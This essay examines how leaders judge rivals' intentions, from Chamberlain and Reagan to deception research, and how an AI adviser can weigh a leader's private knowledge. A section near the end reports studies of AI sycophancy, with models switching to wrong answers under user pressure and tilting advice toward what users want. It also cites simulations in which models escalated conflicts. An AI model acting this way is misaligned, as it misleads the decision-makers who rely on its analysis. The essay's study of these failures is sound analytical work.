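Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied how governments judge an enemy's long-term intentions. Her three cases are British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and second Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials.

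Theorists of international relations have mostly given two accounts of how observers should judge a rival's intentions. One is that they should watch military capabilities, since a state that builds up its forces is probably planning to use them. The other is that they should watch for actions an aggressor would be reluctant to take, such as pulling troops out of a foreign war. Statements are weak evidence because an aggressor can say the same things as a peaceful leader.

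Yarhi-Milo proposes a third account, the selective attention thesis, which fitted her cases better than the other two. Leaders rely heavily on vivid information, especially their impressions from meetings, and interpret the rest to fit what they already believe. Intelligence agencies put most of their effort into counting weapons, so they infer intentions from the count.

The Carter administration shows how much prior beliefs matter. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, already believed that the Soviet Union had a plan to expand. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought it merely took opportunities, and he called the invasion an aberration. President Carter changed his mind dramatically. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June, and had told Congress that the two of them now had a better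 sense of each other "as leaders and as men". Yarhi-Milo thinks the invasion affected Carter so strongly partly because he felt personally betrayed by Brezhnev.

People who brief a leader may find it hard to challenge the leader's impressions of a rival. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, recalled that when the agency's forecast of Brezhnev differed from the president's, he had to admit that Carter might understand Brezhnev better, because Carter had met him and Turner hadn't. An aide will probably feel the same pressure to defer.

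Yarhi-Milo states in her article that she is not asking who judged the enemy correctly. Answering that would first require establishing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders really intended at the time. But one can ask the narrower question of whether the rival went on to do what each observer expected.

### Chamberlain and Hitler

In September 1938 Germany was threatening Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region where many Germans lived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, visited Hitler, who told him privately that he did not want the rest of the country. On 19 September Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had noticed hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but "got the impression that here was a man who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. Chamberlain told ministers that he now had some personal influence over Hitler. Some were sceptical because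 Hitler had broken promises before.

Britain agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, and in March 1939 Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia. Within days Chamberlain told the cabinet that it could not rely on any Nazi assurance.

Unlike his colleagues, Chamberlain had heard Hitler make the promise in person. Others had judged Hitler better without that experience. Sir Robert Vansittart, a senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the borders of Eastern Europe soon. He relied on Hitler's writings and speeches, German broadcasts and the militarisation of German society, all of which an AI adviser could have studied.

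But an adviser with different inputs could have made Chamberlain's mistake. The British chiefs of staff, who tracked German weapons production, also believed during the crisis that Germany did not want all of Czechoslovakia. In April 1938 they had estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

The impression also affected how Chamberlain treated later evidence. That winter, intelligence reports indicated that Hitler was seriously considering an attack in the West. Most of the cabinet began to doubt that his aims were limited, but Chamberlain questioned the reports and preferred the reassurances of his ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, who had also come to trust Hitler. On 9 March, days before the invasion, Henderson still thought Hitler as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman.

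A leader can misread a rival and still choose the right policy. According to HistoryNet's review of David Faber's *Munich, 1938*, some historians since the 1980s have described Chamberlain as a prudent statesman who knew that Britain was weak, while Faber revives the older view that he deluded himself about Hitler. If Britain needed time to rearm, a prime minister who completely distrusted Hitler might have made the same concession. So the aide should first ask the leader, "Would you decide differently if you were wrong about this rival?" If the answer is no, there is little point in testing the reading.

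### Reagan and Gorbachev

President Ronald Reagan's trust in Mikhail Gorbachev is the usual example on the other side. They held four summits between November 1985 and May 1988, and Reagan later wrote of a chemistry between them that was close to friendship. But the meetings changed his mind only slowly. A month after the first summit, he still believed Gorbachev was pursuing traditional Soviet goals, and he saw Soviet intentions as expansionist until mid-1987.

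Reagan's view shifted in response to Gorbachev's actions. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted an American proposal on medium-range missiles that required the Soviet Union to give up more than the United States. In 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and independent courts. By the middle of that year Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, believed that Soviet intentions had fundamentally changed.

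The American intelligence agencies, including the CIA, gave the president a different account in their joint assessments, called National Intelligence Estimates. In those of 1985 to 1987, they judged that Gorbachev wanted calmer relations mainly to reduce American pressure while he restored Soviet strength. Throughout 1987 and 1988 they considered his initiatives merely tactical. The CIA did not foresee the withdrawal from Afghanistan, or the cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe that Gorbachev announced in December 1988. The agencies did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, and five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November they were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

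Reagan and Shultz did much better than the agencies, and they had things from their meetings that the agencies could not get by counting missiles. Some of these were feelings, but others were information:

- In September 1987 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, privately told Shultz that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Gorbachev did not confirm the withdrawal in public until February 1988.
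- Reagan gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union. Neither of them discussed this publicly, but by late 1987 some of the people on the lists were receiving exit permits.

Shevardnadze's statement was a forecast that others could check within a year, and Shultz had it five months before the public did. The lists were a small test of whether Gorbachev would respond to a private request. He gave up little by granting permits, so they were weak evidence of his wider aims, but Reagan could have recorded that evidence and passed it on.

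It is less clear how much the chemistry added. By mid-1988 the missile treaty, the withdrawal and the proposed reforms were all public. An adviser that gave proper weight to actions an insincere government would be unlikely to take could have concluded, without meeting Gorbachev, that Soviet policy was changing. The agencies had the same public evidence and explained it away, so the case may be stronger evidence against inferring intentions from weapons than for judging people in person.

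Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's first defence secretary, never changed his mind about Soviet intentions, even after he left office. He had far less contact with the Soviet leaders than Reagan or Shultz did. That could mean that people learn about their rivals by meeting them, or that they are charmed into a favourable view, which in this case happened to be right.

### Why famous cases are a poor guide

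Chamberlain's impression of Hitler confirmed what he needed to believe, because his policy depended on Hitler having limited aims. Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", formed an impression that went against a belief he had held for years.

A leader's impression of a rival probably deserves less weight when it matches what the leader already believed or wanted. If a leader would have come home reassured whether or not the rival was sincere, the reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the adviser should ignore it. Reassurance from a leader who went in suspicious is somewhat better evidence. In the ceasefire example, the leader wanted to fight on before the meeting, so "he's finished" is less informative than it would be from a leader who had hoped to sign.

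Two cases can't establish this, though, and adding more famous ones doesn't help much. Political scientists who distrust personal diplomacy also cite President George W. Bush, according to William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*. After meeting Vladimir Putin in 2001, Bush called him trustworthy and said he had got "a sense of his soul". His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, later said Bush had naively trusted Putin. Counting Carter's view of Brezhnev, that makes four warm impressions, and three of the rivals later disappointed the leader who had trusted them.

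That doesn't mean that three-quarters of warm impressions are wrong, because historians remember these meetings for the dramatic events that followed. Leaders also meet rivals, judge correctly that nothing will change, and attract no attention. Unfounded distrust is even harder to count, because a leader who wrongly decides that a rival is lying may never learn that peace was available. *The Personal Touch* (Hall and Yarhi-Milo, 2012) discusses one unfavourable impression, which President Kennedy formed of Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, but most of its evidence, like most of the debate, concerns Chamberlain and Reagan.

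### The case for meeting in person

The political scientist Marcus Holmes defends personal diplomacy in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*. He argues that scholars have tended to dismiss it because they assume nobody can know another person's intentions. Diplomats who practice it regularly call it invaluable. Holmes thinks neuroscience supports the diplomats, and he reexamines major meetings from Munich to the end of the Cold War.

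He told William & Mary, where he teaches, that people who meet in person partly simulate in their own brains what is happening in the other person's. He says this gives them clues about intent that "under certain conditions, can be quite accurate", and that phone calls and written messages don't provide the same access.

Holmes's example is Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that simulated a war with the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack and readied their nuclear forces. Reagan concluded that he had to meet a Soviet leader and explain that the United States did not intend to attack. Holmes credits this insight with changing Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union.

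In that example, though, the benefit comes from the rival reading Reagan. That is a good reason to hold summits, but a government could accept it without trusting its own leader's impressions. Hall and Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders treat personal impressions as credible evidence of sincerity explains why those impressions influence policy, but it doesn't show that they are accurate either.

The words "under certain conditions" also matter, because simulating a person's state of mind from his face and voice works only if his face and voice express it. A rival at a summit has had weeks to prepare, knows roughly what the visitor hopes to see, and has usually spent a career persuading people. The enemy's president may be exhausted, or he may be pretending to be so that the leader will gamble on another offensive, which he is ready to defeat.

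### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 people who judged in real time, without training or special aids, whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly judged 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

People believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so they were only about 1.15 times as likely to believe a true statement as a lie. With this likelihood ratio, a leader who thought there was a 50% chance that the rival was sincere, and then found him convincing, should raise that estimate to about 54%. Even the clinician's hunch in the example of Meehl's formula was stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1.5.

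The meta-analysis also found that people tend to regard those they are interacting with as honest, so meeting a rival in person may make a leader more trusting without making the leader more accurate. People judge lies more accurately when they can hear them than when they can only see them, which suggests that a recording may be more useful than a rival's facial expression. People who are highly motivated to be believed also appear more deceptive, so a president who desperately needs the ceasefire could seem to be lying while telling the truth.

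Negotiating for a living may not make leaders better at this than most people. Police officers, detectives and judges seem to do no better than students, and people who feel sure of their judgement are no more accurate than those who don't.

Diplomacy differs from the experiments in ways that could help a leader read a rival. Someone who has met a rival five times can notice when he departs from his usual manner, and can compare what he says with intelligence reports. But a rival can be sincere and still not do what he says, as Nixon may have been with Thieu.

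### Actions and private messages

A rival also sends signals through his actions and private messages. Katagiri and Min measured how both kinds affected the White House during the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin.

The researchers collected more than 18,000 declassified documents, made up of State Department cables recording what Soviet officials said in private, translations of Soviet public statements, and White House papers on Berlin. They classified about 1,900 passages by hand, according to whether the speaker or writer expressed or perceived a Soviet willingness to use force, and then trained software to classify the rest. They also used newspaper reports to list 91 hostile actions, including the building of the Berlin Wall and seven nuclear or missile tests. In all but ten, the other side stopped or detained a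 military convoy or transport.

The White House produced an average of about 2.5 documents a week that expressed concern about Soviet willingness to use force. The table shows how much one more signal of each kind eventually added to that average. The ranges cover analyses with and without controls for events such as American elections. The range for hostile actions also covers an analysis that used statements by all officials.

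| Signal | Increase in concerned White House documents |
|---|---|
| One hostile action | 12% to 16% |
| One private threat from a senior Soviet official | 5% to 8% |
| One public threat from a senior Soviet official | 2% to 3%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

Katagiri and Min found that an action had about eight times the effect of a private message when they counted messages from officials of every rank. They also found that public statements varied more than private ones, probably because a government makes them for several audiences. A private message has one audience, so it can be more precise.

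This seems to conflict with Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders rely on personal impressions, but the studies measured different things. Katagiri and Min counted documents from the whole White House about a threat that changed from week to week, while Yarhi-Milo traced what a few top people believed about an enemy's long-term aims. Neither study shows that the beliefs were correct. Katagiri and Min also assume that when private threats and White House concern rose together, the threats helped cause the concern.

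Even so, their results help separate the value of private messages from the value of meeting face to face, which leaders tend to confuse when they talk about personal contact. The private messages in the study reached Washington as written cables, so they were useful without anyone there seeing the sender's face, and an official can give a cable to an adviser.

Min adds that talks between leaders are less likely to be truly private than talks between their officials, and give both sides more reason to posture. Letters can avoid some of these problems. In October 1961 Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that their correspondence could be free of Cold War polemics if they kept it wholly private.

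Actions aren't always clear either. During the Middle East war of October 1973, the United States put its forces on high alert to show resolve. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled and concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from Watergate. In the ceasefire example, the adviser may have data showing that the enemy has withdrawn a brigade, but not whether the brigade has gone home or is resting before an attack. A private explanation from the enemy's president would be useful if the leader can later check it against where the brigade went.

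### Simulated rivals

AI can now do some of the work of reading a rival. The CIA has spent two years developing a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The chatbot helps with the agency's long-standing work of combining spies' reports and public information into profiles that help predict what leaders will do.

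An adviser with a tool like this could play the enemy's president before the leader meets him and estimate how he would respond to each proposal. It would have read far more of his speeches than the leader has, and his personal charm would not sway it. But a fluent imitation can be wrong, and the CIA doesn't seem to have published how often its virtual leaders correctly predict what the real ones do.

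*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six widely used language models with human decision-makers in four geopolitical simulations, run by graduate programmes in policy and business with the New Lines Institute, a think tank. In each round the models chose an economic, security or political action and justified it. A test like this shows how closely a model's choices resemble those of people in a training exercise, but not whether the model would predict a particular president, who may be more reckless than any student.

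*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which the models playing states all escalated at first, never de-escalated during a simulation, and tended to start arms races. It also reports that one small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that models were most aggressive when they played the United States. Those models are old, and newer ones may behave quite differently. But if a simulated president's aggression depends on which model plays him, the adviser should run the simulation on several models and report where the results differ.

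A government could also test the simulation on decisions the real rival has made since the model's training data ended. It would ask the simulation to predict each decision using only what was known beforehand, and count the correct predictions. The simulation should have to beat a simple rule, such as predicting that the rival will do whatever he did last time. If he repeated himself in 28 of 40 decisions, a simulation that gets 26 right is less accurate than that rule. The leader could make the same 40 predictions from memory, but would find it hard to ignore what happened next.

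### Writing down what the leader saw

*AI and Expertise*, an article in a CIA journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate. It divides that work into sensing (collecting information) and sense-making. A leader usually has to delegate both, because nobody can sit in on another government's deliberations. At a summit, the leader does the sensing in person but can still leave much of the sense-making to others.

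The leader should therefore tell the adviser what the rival said, what he offered, and what had changed since their last meeting. A verdict such as "He's finished" mixes those observations with the leader's hopes, the morning's briefing and the rival's acting. The adviser can't separate them, and if it already has the briefing, it may count that information twice. The table gives some invented examples.

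| Verdict | Observation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| He's finished | He asked twice whether the ceasefire could begin before winter. In March he refused to discuss dates. | See whether his negotiators press for an early date |
| I can trust him | He promised to release 40 prisoners by the 10th | Count the prisoners on the 10th |
| His generals are deserting him | His army chief attended the last two meetings and missed this one without explanation | Find out where the army chief was |

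The simulation can show which observations are worth reporting. If the virtual president refuses to discuss dates in 19 runs out of 20 and the real president raises the subject himself, the leader has learned something the adviser did not expect. If the real president does exactly what the simulation predicted, the meeting has probably added little, however intense it felt.

The leader should write the notes on the same day, before reading anyone else's account. The interpreter should do the same separately, before the two talk and influence each other's memory. If the interpreter also heard the rival offer to discuss one of the occupied towns, the leader's memory is close to established fact. But if the interpreter heard him say only that the towns were "a painful subject," comparing the notes has saved the government from a serious mistake.

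The aide can then ask the leader about each observation, "How likely would you be to see this if he were pretending?" Suppose the adviser puts the chance that the enemy will return both towns by spring at 25%, and fighting on is the better choice only if that chance is above 50%. The leader thinks an enemy president who was ready to give way would look exhausted 70% of the time, and one who was playing for time could manage to look exhausted 60% of the time. Seeing him look exhausted then raises the chance only to 28%.

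An unprompted offer to discuss one of the towns would be stronger evidence. If a president who was ready to give way would make that offer 40% of the time, and one who was playing for time only 10%, the chance that he is ready to give way rises to 57%, which is enough to reverse the decision. But if the second figure is 20%, the chance is only 40%. The aide should press the leader hardest on how often a president who was playing for time would make the same offer.

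## Giving the knowledge to the adviser

Once the aide has tested a leader's private knowledge, the simplest next step is to tell the adviser. If the adviser then changes its recommendation, the leader no longer needs to override it. If the recommendation stays the same, the leader has learned that the fact matters less than it seemed to.

The adviser states what would change its advice and asks the leader about it. The leader supplies evidence, and the adviser repeats the analysis and shows what changed. In an invented example, enemy forces are threatening a hilltop position, and the leader can reinforce it or withdraw. Reinforcing is worth +60 if an ally joins the fighting and −40 if it doesn't, because the army would probably lose the reinforcements along with the hill. Withdrawing is worth 0. The adviser puts the chance that the ally joins at 30% and recommends withdrawing.

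### Asking what would change the advice

If the chance that the ally joins is p, reinforcing is worth 60p − 40(1 − p) on average. Withdrawing is worth 0, so the switching point is 40%, above which reinforcing is the better choice. At the adviser's estimate of 30%, reinforcing is worth −10.

A leader who hears only "withdraw" can't tell how wrong the adviser would have to be for the advice to change. The adviser should therefore also give the switching point, which is the probability at which its advice would change. If that point is above 35%, a rumour that raises the chance to 35% can be true and still make no difference to the advice.

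Private knowledge can also move the switching point. Suppose the leader has secretly promised a neighbouring country not to give up the hill without a fight, and breaking that promise would lower the value of withdrawing from 0 to −10. The switching point then falls to 30%, which equals the adviser's estimate. The adviser should therefore ask what the leader knows about the ally that isn't in the documents, and what the leader knows about the downsides of withdrawing.

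AI models don't reliably ask such questions unprompted. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. Models ranging from 8 billion to more than 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and mostly guessed the missing information instead. The larger models were not clearly better. The strongest systems of late 2026 may behave differently, but an aide shouldn't assume so.

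*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that AI models could recognise ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but rarely asked for clarification when simply given the same questions to answer. They asked even less often when they were also given retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This is worrying for governments, because an adviser connected to thousands of cables may be less likely to ask about what the cables leave out.

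Researchers have tried several ways of getting models to ask for missing information. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) trains models on dialogues in which every gap leads to a question, which would take too much of a prime minister's time. Fu and Du (2025), in *First Ask Then Answer*, instruct a model to ask all its questions at once before it answers, and report much better answers. A single round of questions suits a leader with little time.

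*CLAIM* (2026) has a model draft several questions, label the kind of information each would bring, avoid repeating a kind, and choose the question that would reduce its uncertainty most. A strategic adviser needs a slightly different test, because some uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. The adviser may be very unsure whether the enemy will attack on Monday or Thursday, but if it would recommend withdrawing either way, the question isn't worth the leader's time. The adviser should first ask about whatever could move an estimate past a switching point.

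### Supplying the evidence instead of the conclusion

The leader answers, "They're coming, I have it from the top." An adviser that simply accepted this conclusion would put the chance of the ally's troops joining at nearly 100%. But the leader's evidence is that the ally's president said on the telephone on Tuesday that her troops would join if the enemy attacked the hill.

To use this evidence, the adviser needs to know how often allies who would join give such an assurance, and how often allies who wouldn't join do. Suppose that 90% of allies who would join give one, and so do 45% of those who wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is 90 / 45 = 2. The adviser's 30% estimate is equivalent to odds of 3 to 7, and the assurance doubles these to 6 to 7. The chance that the ally joins is now 46%, which is above the switching point, so the advice reverses.

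If 75% of the allies who wouldn't join would still give the assurance, the ratio is only 1.2. The chance that the ally will join then rises to 34%, and the adviser still recommends withdrawing. The advice changes only if the ratio is at least 1.56, which means no more than 58% of the allies who wouldn't join would give the assurance. The alliance records and the questions about an ally's exact words, conditions and preparations can help the aide estimate this percentage.

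An ally's failure to give an assurance is also evidence. With the 90% and 45% figures, if the leader asked for an assurance and didn't get one, the chance that the ally joins falls from 30% to 7%. Leaders are unlikely to bring up a refusal themselves, so the adviser should ask "Did you request a commitment, and what was the reply?" instead of "Have they promised anything?"

Asking the leader how much to adjust the adviser's estimate of the chance that the ally joins may work better than asking for the leader's own estimate. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared asking people for a full forecast with asking them only how much an algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that they have and it doesn't use. They proved in a simplified model that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people make random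 errors, and experiments with students and online workers supported this.

Asking the leader for a full forecast makes them repeat work the algorithm has already done. To estimate how likely the ally is to join, the leader has to weigh its newspapers, army and elections as well as Tuesday's call, and might say 55% in the morning and 40% when tired. Asking only about the call keeps errors in weighing the other evidence out of the answer.

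But the advantage shrinks as people's errors in handling their private information grow. Someone who knows about a sales promotion may have seen many promotions, whereas a leader may have received only two or three wartime promises. The leader's guess about how strong the call is as evidence could therefore be erratic, which is a reason to break it into parts. The review *Forecasting* (2020) cites a study in which people adjusted forecasts more accurately when they split the judgement into easier tasks. The leader's tasks could be to report the words used on the call, estimate how often a sincere ally would use them, and estimate how often an insincere one would.

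The wording of a question can even change the direction of the error. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* reports experiments in which people reacted too little to a signal when they inferred the situation that had produced it, but too much to the same signal when they revised a forecast of what would happen next. A leader might therefore give the call too little weight when asked "Is she sincere?" and too much when asked "Will she send troops?"

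If the leader gives only an overall figure, the aide can still work out the effect of the new information by asking what the leader would have said before the call. *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* describes this method, in which the researcher divides each person's probabilities by those that public information alone would produce. Suppose the leader says 55% now and would have said 40% before Tuesday. The odds have risen from 2:3 to 11:9, a factor of about 1.8. Multiplying the adviser's odds by the same factor raises its estimate from 30% to 44%. This works only if the leader remembers the earlier view accurately, and people who have just heard good news tend to think they expected it.

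It would be better still if the leader wrote down the evidence before reading the adviser's recommendation. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At several points, the specialists had to choose between two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour each time. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

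A leader who has already read a good case for withdrawing may start to remember the president's promise as vaguer than it was. The study also shows how a leader could report as personal knowledge something that first came from the AI.

### Running the analysis again

The adviser should then repeat the analysis with the new evidence and show the new results next to the old ones. For the hill, it might produce this table. The second, third and fourth rows assume that, of the allies who would join, 90% would give the assurance.

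| Share of allies who would give the assurance but not join | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the ally joins | Value of reinforcing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance entered | none | 30% | −10 | Withdraw |
| 75% | 1.2 | 34% | −6 | Withdraw |
| 58% | 1.56 | 40% | 0 | Either |
| 45% | 2 | 46% | +6 | Reinforce |

The aide should check that the adviser hasn't changed anything else in its analysis. If it has also raised the value of holding the hill from 60 to 80, the leader's call can't explain that change, because the call was about the ally. A language model that writes a new analysis each time can easily make such a change without mentioning it.

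The decision is also close. Even when the advice reverses, reinforcing scores only 6 points more than withdrawing in the table, and that result depends on someone's guess about insincere allies. The adviser should look for an option that depends less on that guess.

Suppose the position can hold for a week while the leader asks the ally to send a liaison officer, and waiting lowers the payoff by 2. An ally that would join sends an officer 80% of the time, and an ally that wouldn't join sends one 20% of the time. Reinforcing only if an officer arrives has an expected payoff of about 16 if the assurance has a ratio of 2, and about 9 if the ratio is 1.2. Either way, this is better than reinforcing or withdrawing immediately, so the leader and the adviser no longer have to agree on how strong the telephone call was as evidence.

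### When the knowledge is secret

The leader may not be allowed to type the president's words into the adviser, or may have promised her not to. How much this matters depends partly on where the adviser runs. In May 2026 the US War Department (formerly the Defense Department) announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks, which it says are at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that Level 6 networks handle secret data and that Level 7 is only a semi-official category.

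So commercial AI models can already work with secret material in the United States. The military had been using Anthropic's models on classified systems before then, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to a senior official, about 90% of that work had already moved to other suppliers. But a model on a secure network doesn't necessarily have the relevant files. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, couldn't connect to their inbox, and that jobs that took 20 minutes with AI at home took four hours on government systems.

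In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to make the most advanced AI models available to national security staff "without delay". Officials had 90 days to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, and 120 days to begin sharing data and models across "enclaves", the separately protected parts of government networks. The memorandum replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25.

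These changes should make it easier for an adviser to hold secret documents from several agencies. But the memorandum's public text has no rule about a leader's own conversations, although its classified annex might. The contents of a telephone call still reach the adviser only if somebody writes them down and decides that the adviser may have them. Software may come to help officials make that decision, since DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial of AI in the classification process.

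When the source must be kept from the adviser, the aide can still enter what it implies. The aide can tell the adviser to double the odds that the ally joins, or to set the chance at 46%, without saying why. The aide can also enter a condition, such as "an extra brigade arrives within ten days of an attack".

A condition gives the adviser more to plan with. If it knows about the ten days, it might recommend a smaller reinforcement that only has to last until the brigade arrives. But the aide also has to enter the condition's probability. Otherwise the adviser will treat the condition as certain and value reinforcing at 60 instead of 6.

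Without the source, the adviser can't check whether its 30% already reflects the mobilisation behind the president's promise, so the leader and the aide have to guard against double counting themselves. The adviser also can't notice that the promise has expired, or that the president who made it has lost an election, so the aide should give each entry without a source an end date.

The number can reveal the secret, as a search for a single ally can, because the adviser's records would show that ally's chance of joining rising from 30% to 46% the day after a call to its president. The aide can hide this by requesting advice for several allies at every 10% step and reading off the relevant line. This protects the number, but a careful observer may still infer the secret from a later order to reinforce the hill.

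### When the adviser flatters the leader

An adviser that accepts whatever the leader tells it cannot check the leader's judgment. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by presenting their own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

Experiments support the concern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models often switched to the wrong answer. They did so more often when the claim came from the user than from a neutral third party, and more often still when it came from a source that seemed credible, such as an expert or a reference work.

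The researchers then added questions that the models had got wrong, with claims supporting the right answer, so that changing an answer was sometimes right. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the answers suggested by users and 98% of those from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. A good adviser would resist a bare opinion and accept strong evidence, but Sonnet 5 accepted most of both and Opus 5 rejected most of both.

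A leader can't solve this by telling the adviser not to flatter. When Shapira and colleagues gave models such instructions, the models also became less willing to accept well-supported corrections. In two smaller models, they identified 1,000 weights that supported flattery and set them to zero. Flattery fell and general ability barely changed, but the models also learned less from reliable sources.

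Flattery can mislead even a leader who reasons well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a person who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it. The person treats the examples as independent evidence and becomes more confident, but gets no closer to the truth. A leader might say that the ally will surely join, and the adviser might reply with three wars in which allies kept their word. If the adviser would have found three such wars whether or not this ally was going to join, the leader has learned nothing from them.

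*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. Users who understand this can correct for the predictable tilt toward flattery, but they still learn less because the AI's answers depend less on the facts. In the model, better-informed users get less tilted advice. The distortion does most harm when what people want differs from what they believe, as with a leader who wants to hold the hill but privately doubts that help will come.

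The best remedy is to run the adviser several times, changing one thing at a time. *SWAY* (2026) uses such comparisons to measure flattery, and Egorov and Sonin show that varying a person's stated wishes and beliefs separately can reveal how much an AI's advice responds to the facts. The aide could use four versions for the hill.

| What the adviser receives | Estimate that a sound adviser would give |
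|---|---|
| Nothing new | 30% |
| "The leader is sure that the ally will join" | 30% or slightly more |
| The president's words and the two percentages (90% and 45%) | 46% |
| The same, with a statement that the leader wants to withdraw | 46% |

If the second version produces 45%, the adviser is deferring to the leader's confidence. If the fourth produces 35%, it is responding to the leader's wishes. The aide should run each version in a new session without the leader's earlier conversations, because they may reveal what the leader wants.

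Who will read the answer seems to have little effect on how far a user's false claims sway a model. Shapira and colleagues told models that either the user or only a private grader would see their answers, and the false claims shifted the answers about equally in both cases. So the aide can't remove the influence of the leader's claims just by promising the adviser that the leader won't see the result. The wording of the claim matters more. In the same study, a user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer moved most models nearly as much as a real result from the tool. "Our ambassador has confirmed it" may therefore carry almost as much weight as the ambassador's cable, so the aide should attach the cable or leave the sentence out.

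These comparisons show how much an input moved the adviser, but the aide still has to judge how much it should have. The estimate may also vary between runs. If it ranges from 25% to 35% with no new input, a single result of 34% is little evidence that the assurance had an effect, so each version needs many runs. A government that changes suppliers, as the Pentagon did in 2026, has to repeat the comparisons, since the two Claude models in the study differed so much even though the same company made both.

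### When the leader shades the evidence

A leader who wants to reinforce the hill can sway the adviser without lying about the call, by being generous about one of the percentages. Suppose the leader believes that 75% of the allies who wouldn't join would still have given the assurance. If the leader writes 55% instead, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.6, the chance that the ally joins rises from 34% to 41%, and the adviser changes its recommendation.

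The leader can order the reinforcement anyway, so the only reason to persuade the adviser is that its approval would help, for instance with a doubtful cabinet. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this sort of situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one person knows a fact and another has to act on it. The speaker can say anything without penalty, the listener can't check it, and the two want somewhat different things.

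Crawford and Sobel found that a speaker whose aims differ from the listener's can't credibly give precise reports, but can sometimes credibly give vague ones. If the listener believed precise reports, the speaker would exaggerate, so the listener doesn't believe them. Suppose the truth is a number from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and the speaker always wants the listener to act as if it were 10 higher. The most the speaker can credibly convey is whether the number is above or below 30. If the difference is 25 or more, the listener learns nothing from the report.

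A leader who wants to hold the hill much more than the adviser's figures assume is in a similar position. Even if the leader has an excellent assurance, an adviser that expects the leader to exaggerate will have reason to treat it as an ordinary one.

One remedy is to remove the difference in aims. Suppose the leader says openly that giving up the hill would be a loss in itself, worth −10 rather than 0. The switching point falls to 30%, so the adviser now recommends reinforcing on the honest estimate of 34%. The leader has the authority to set that value and gains nothing by misstating the evidence. But the adviser's agreement will impress the cabinet less if it depends on how much the leader cares about the hill, so a leader who wants political cover may still prefer to misstate the evidence.

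Another remedy is for the adviser to give the switching point to the aide, who shows it to the leader only after the leader has written down both percentages. The leader will still know which way to skew the percentages, but not by how much. This protection is weak if the leader has already heard the adviser's estimate and can calculate the switching point from it.

Crawford and Sobel's result also assumes that the listener cannot check the claim. An interpreter's separate note of the call, or an estimate of the percentages from an official who doesn't know what the leader wants, gives the adviser firmer evidence than the leader's word alone. Greater secrecy around the call reduces the number of people who can provide such evidence.

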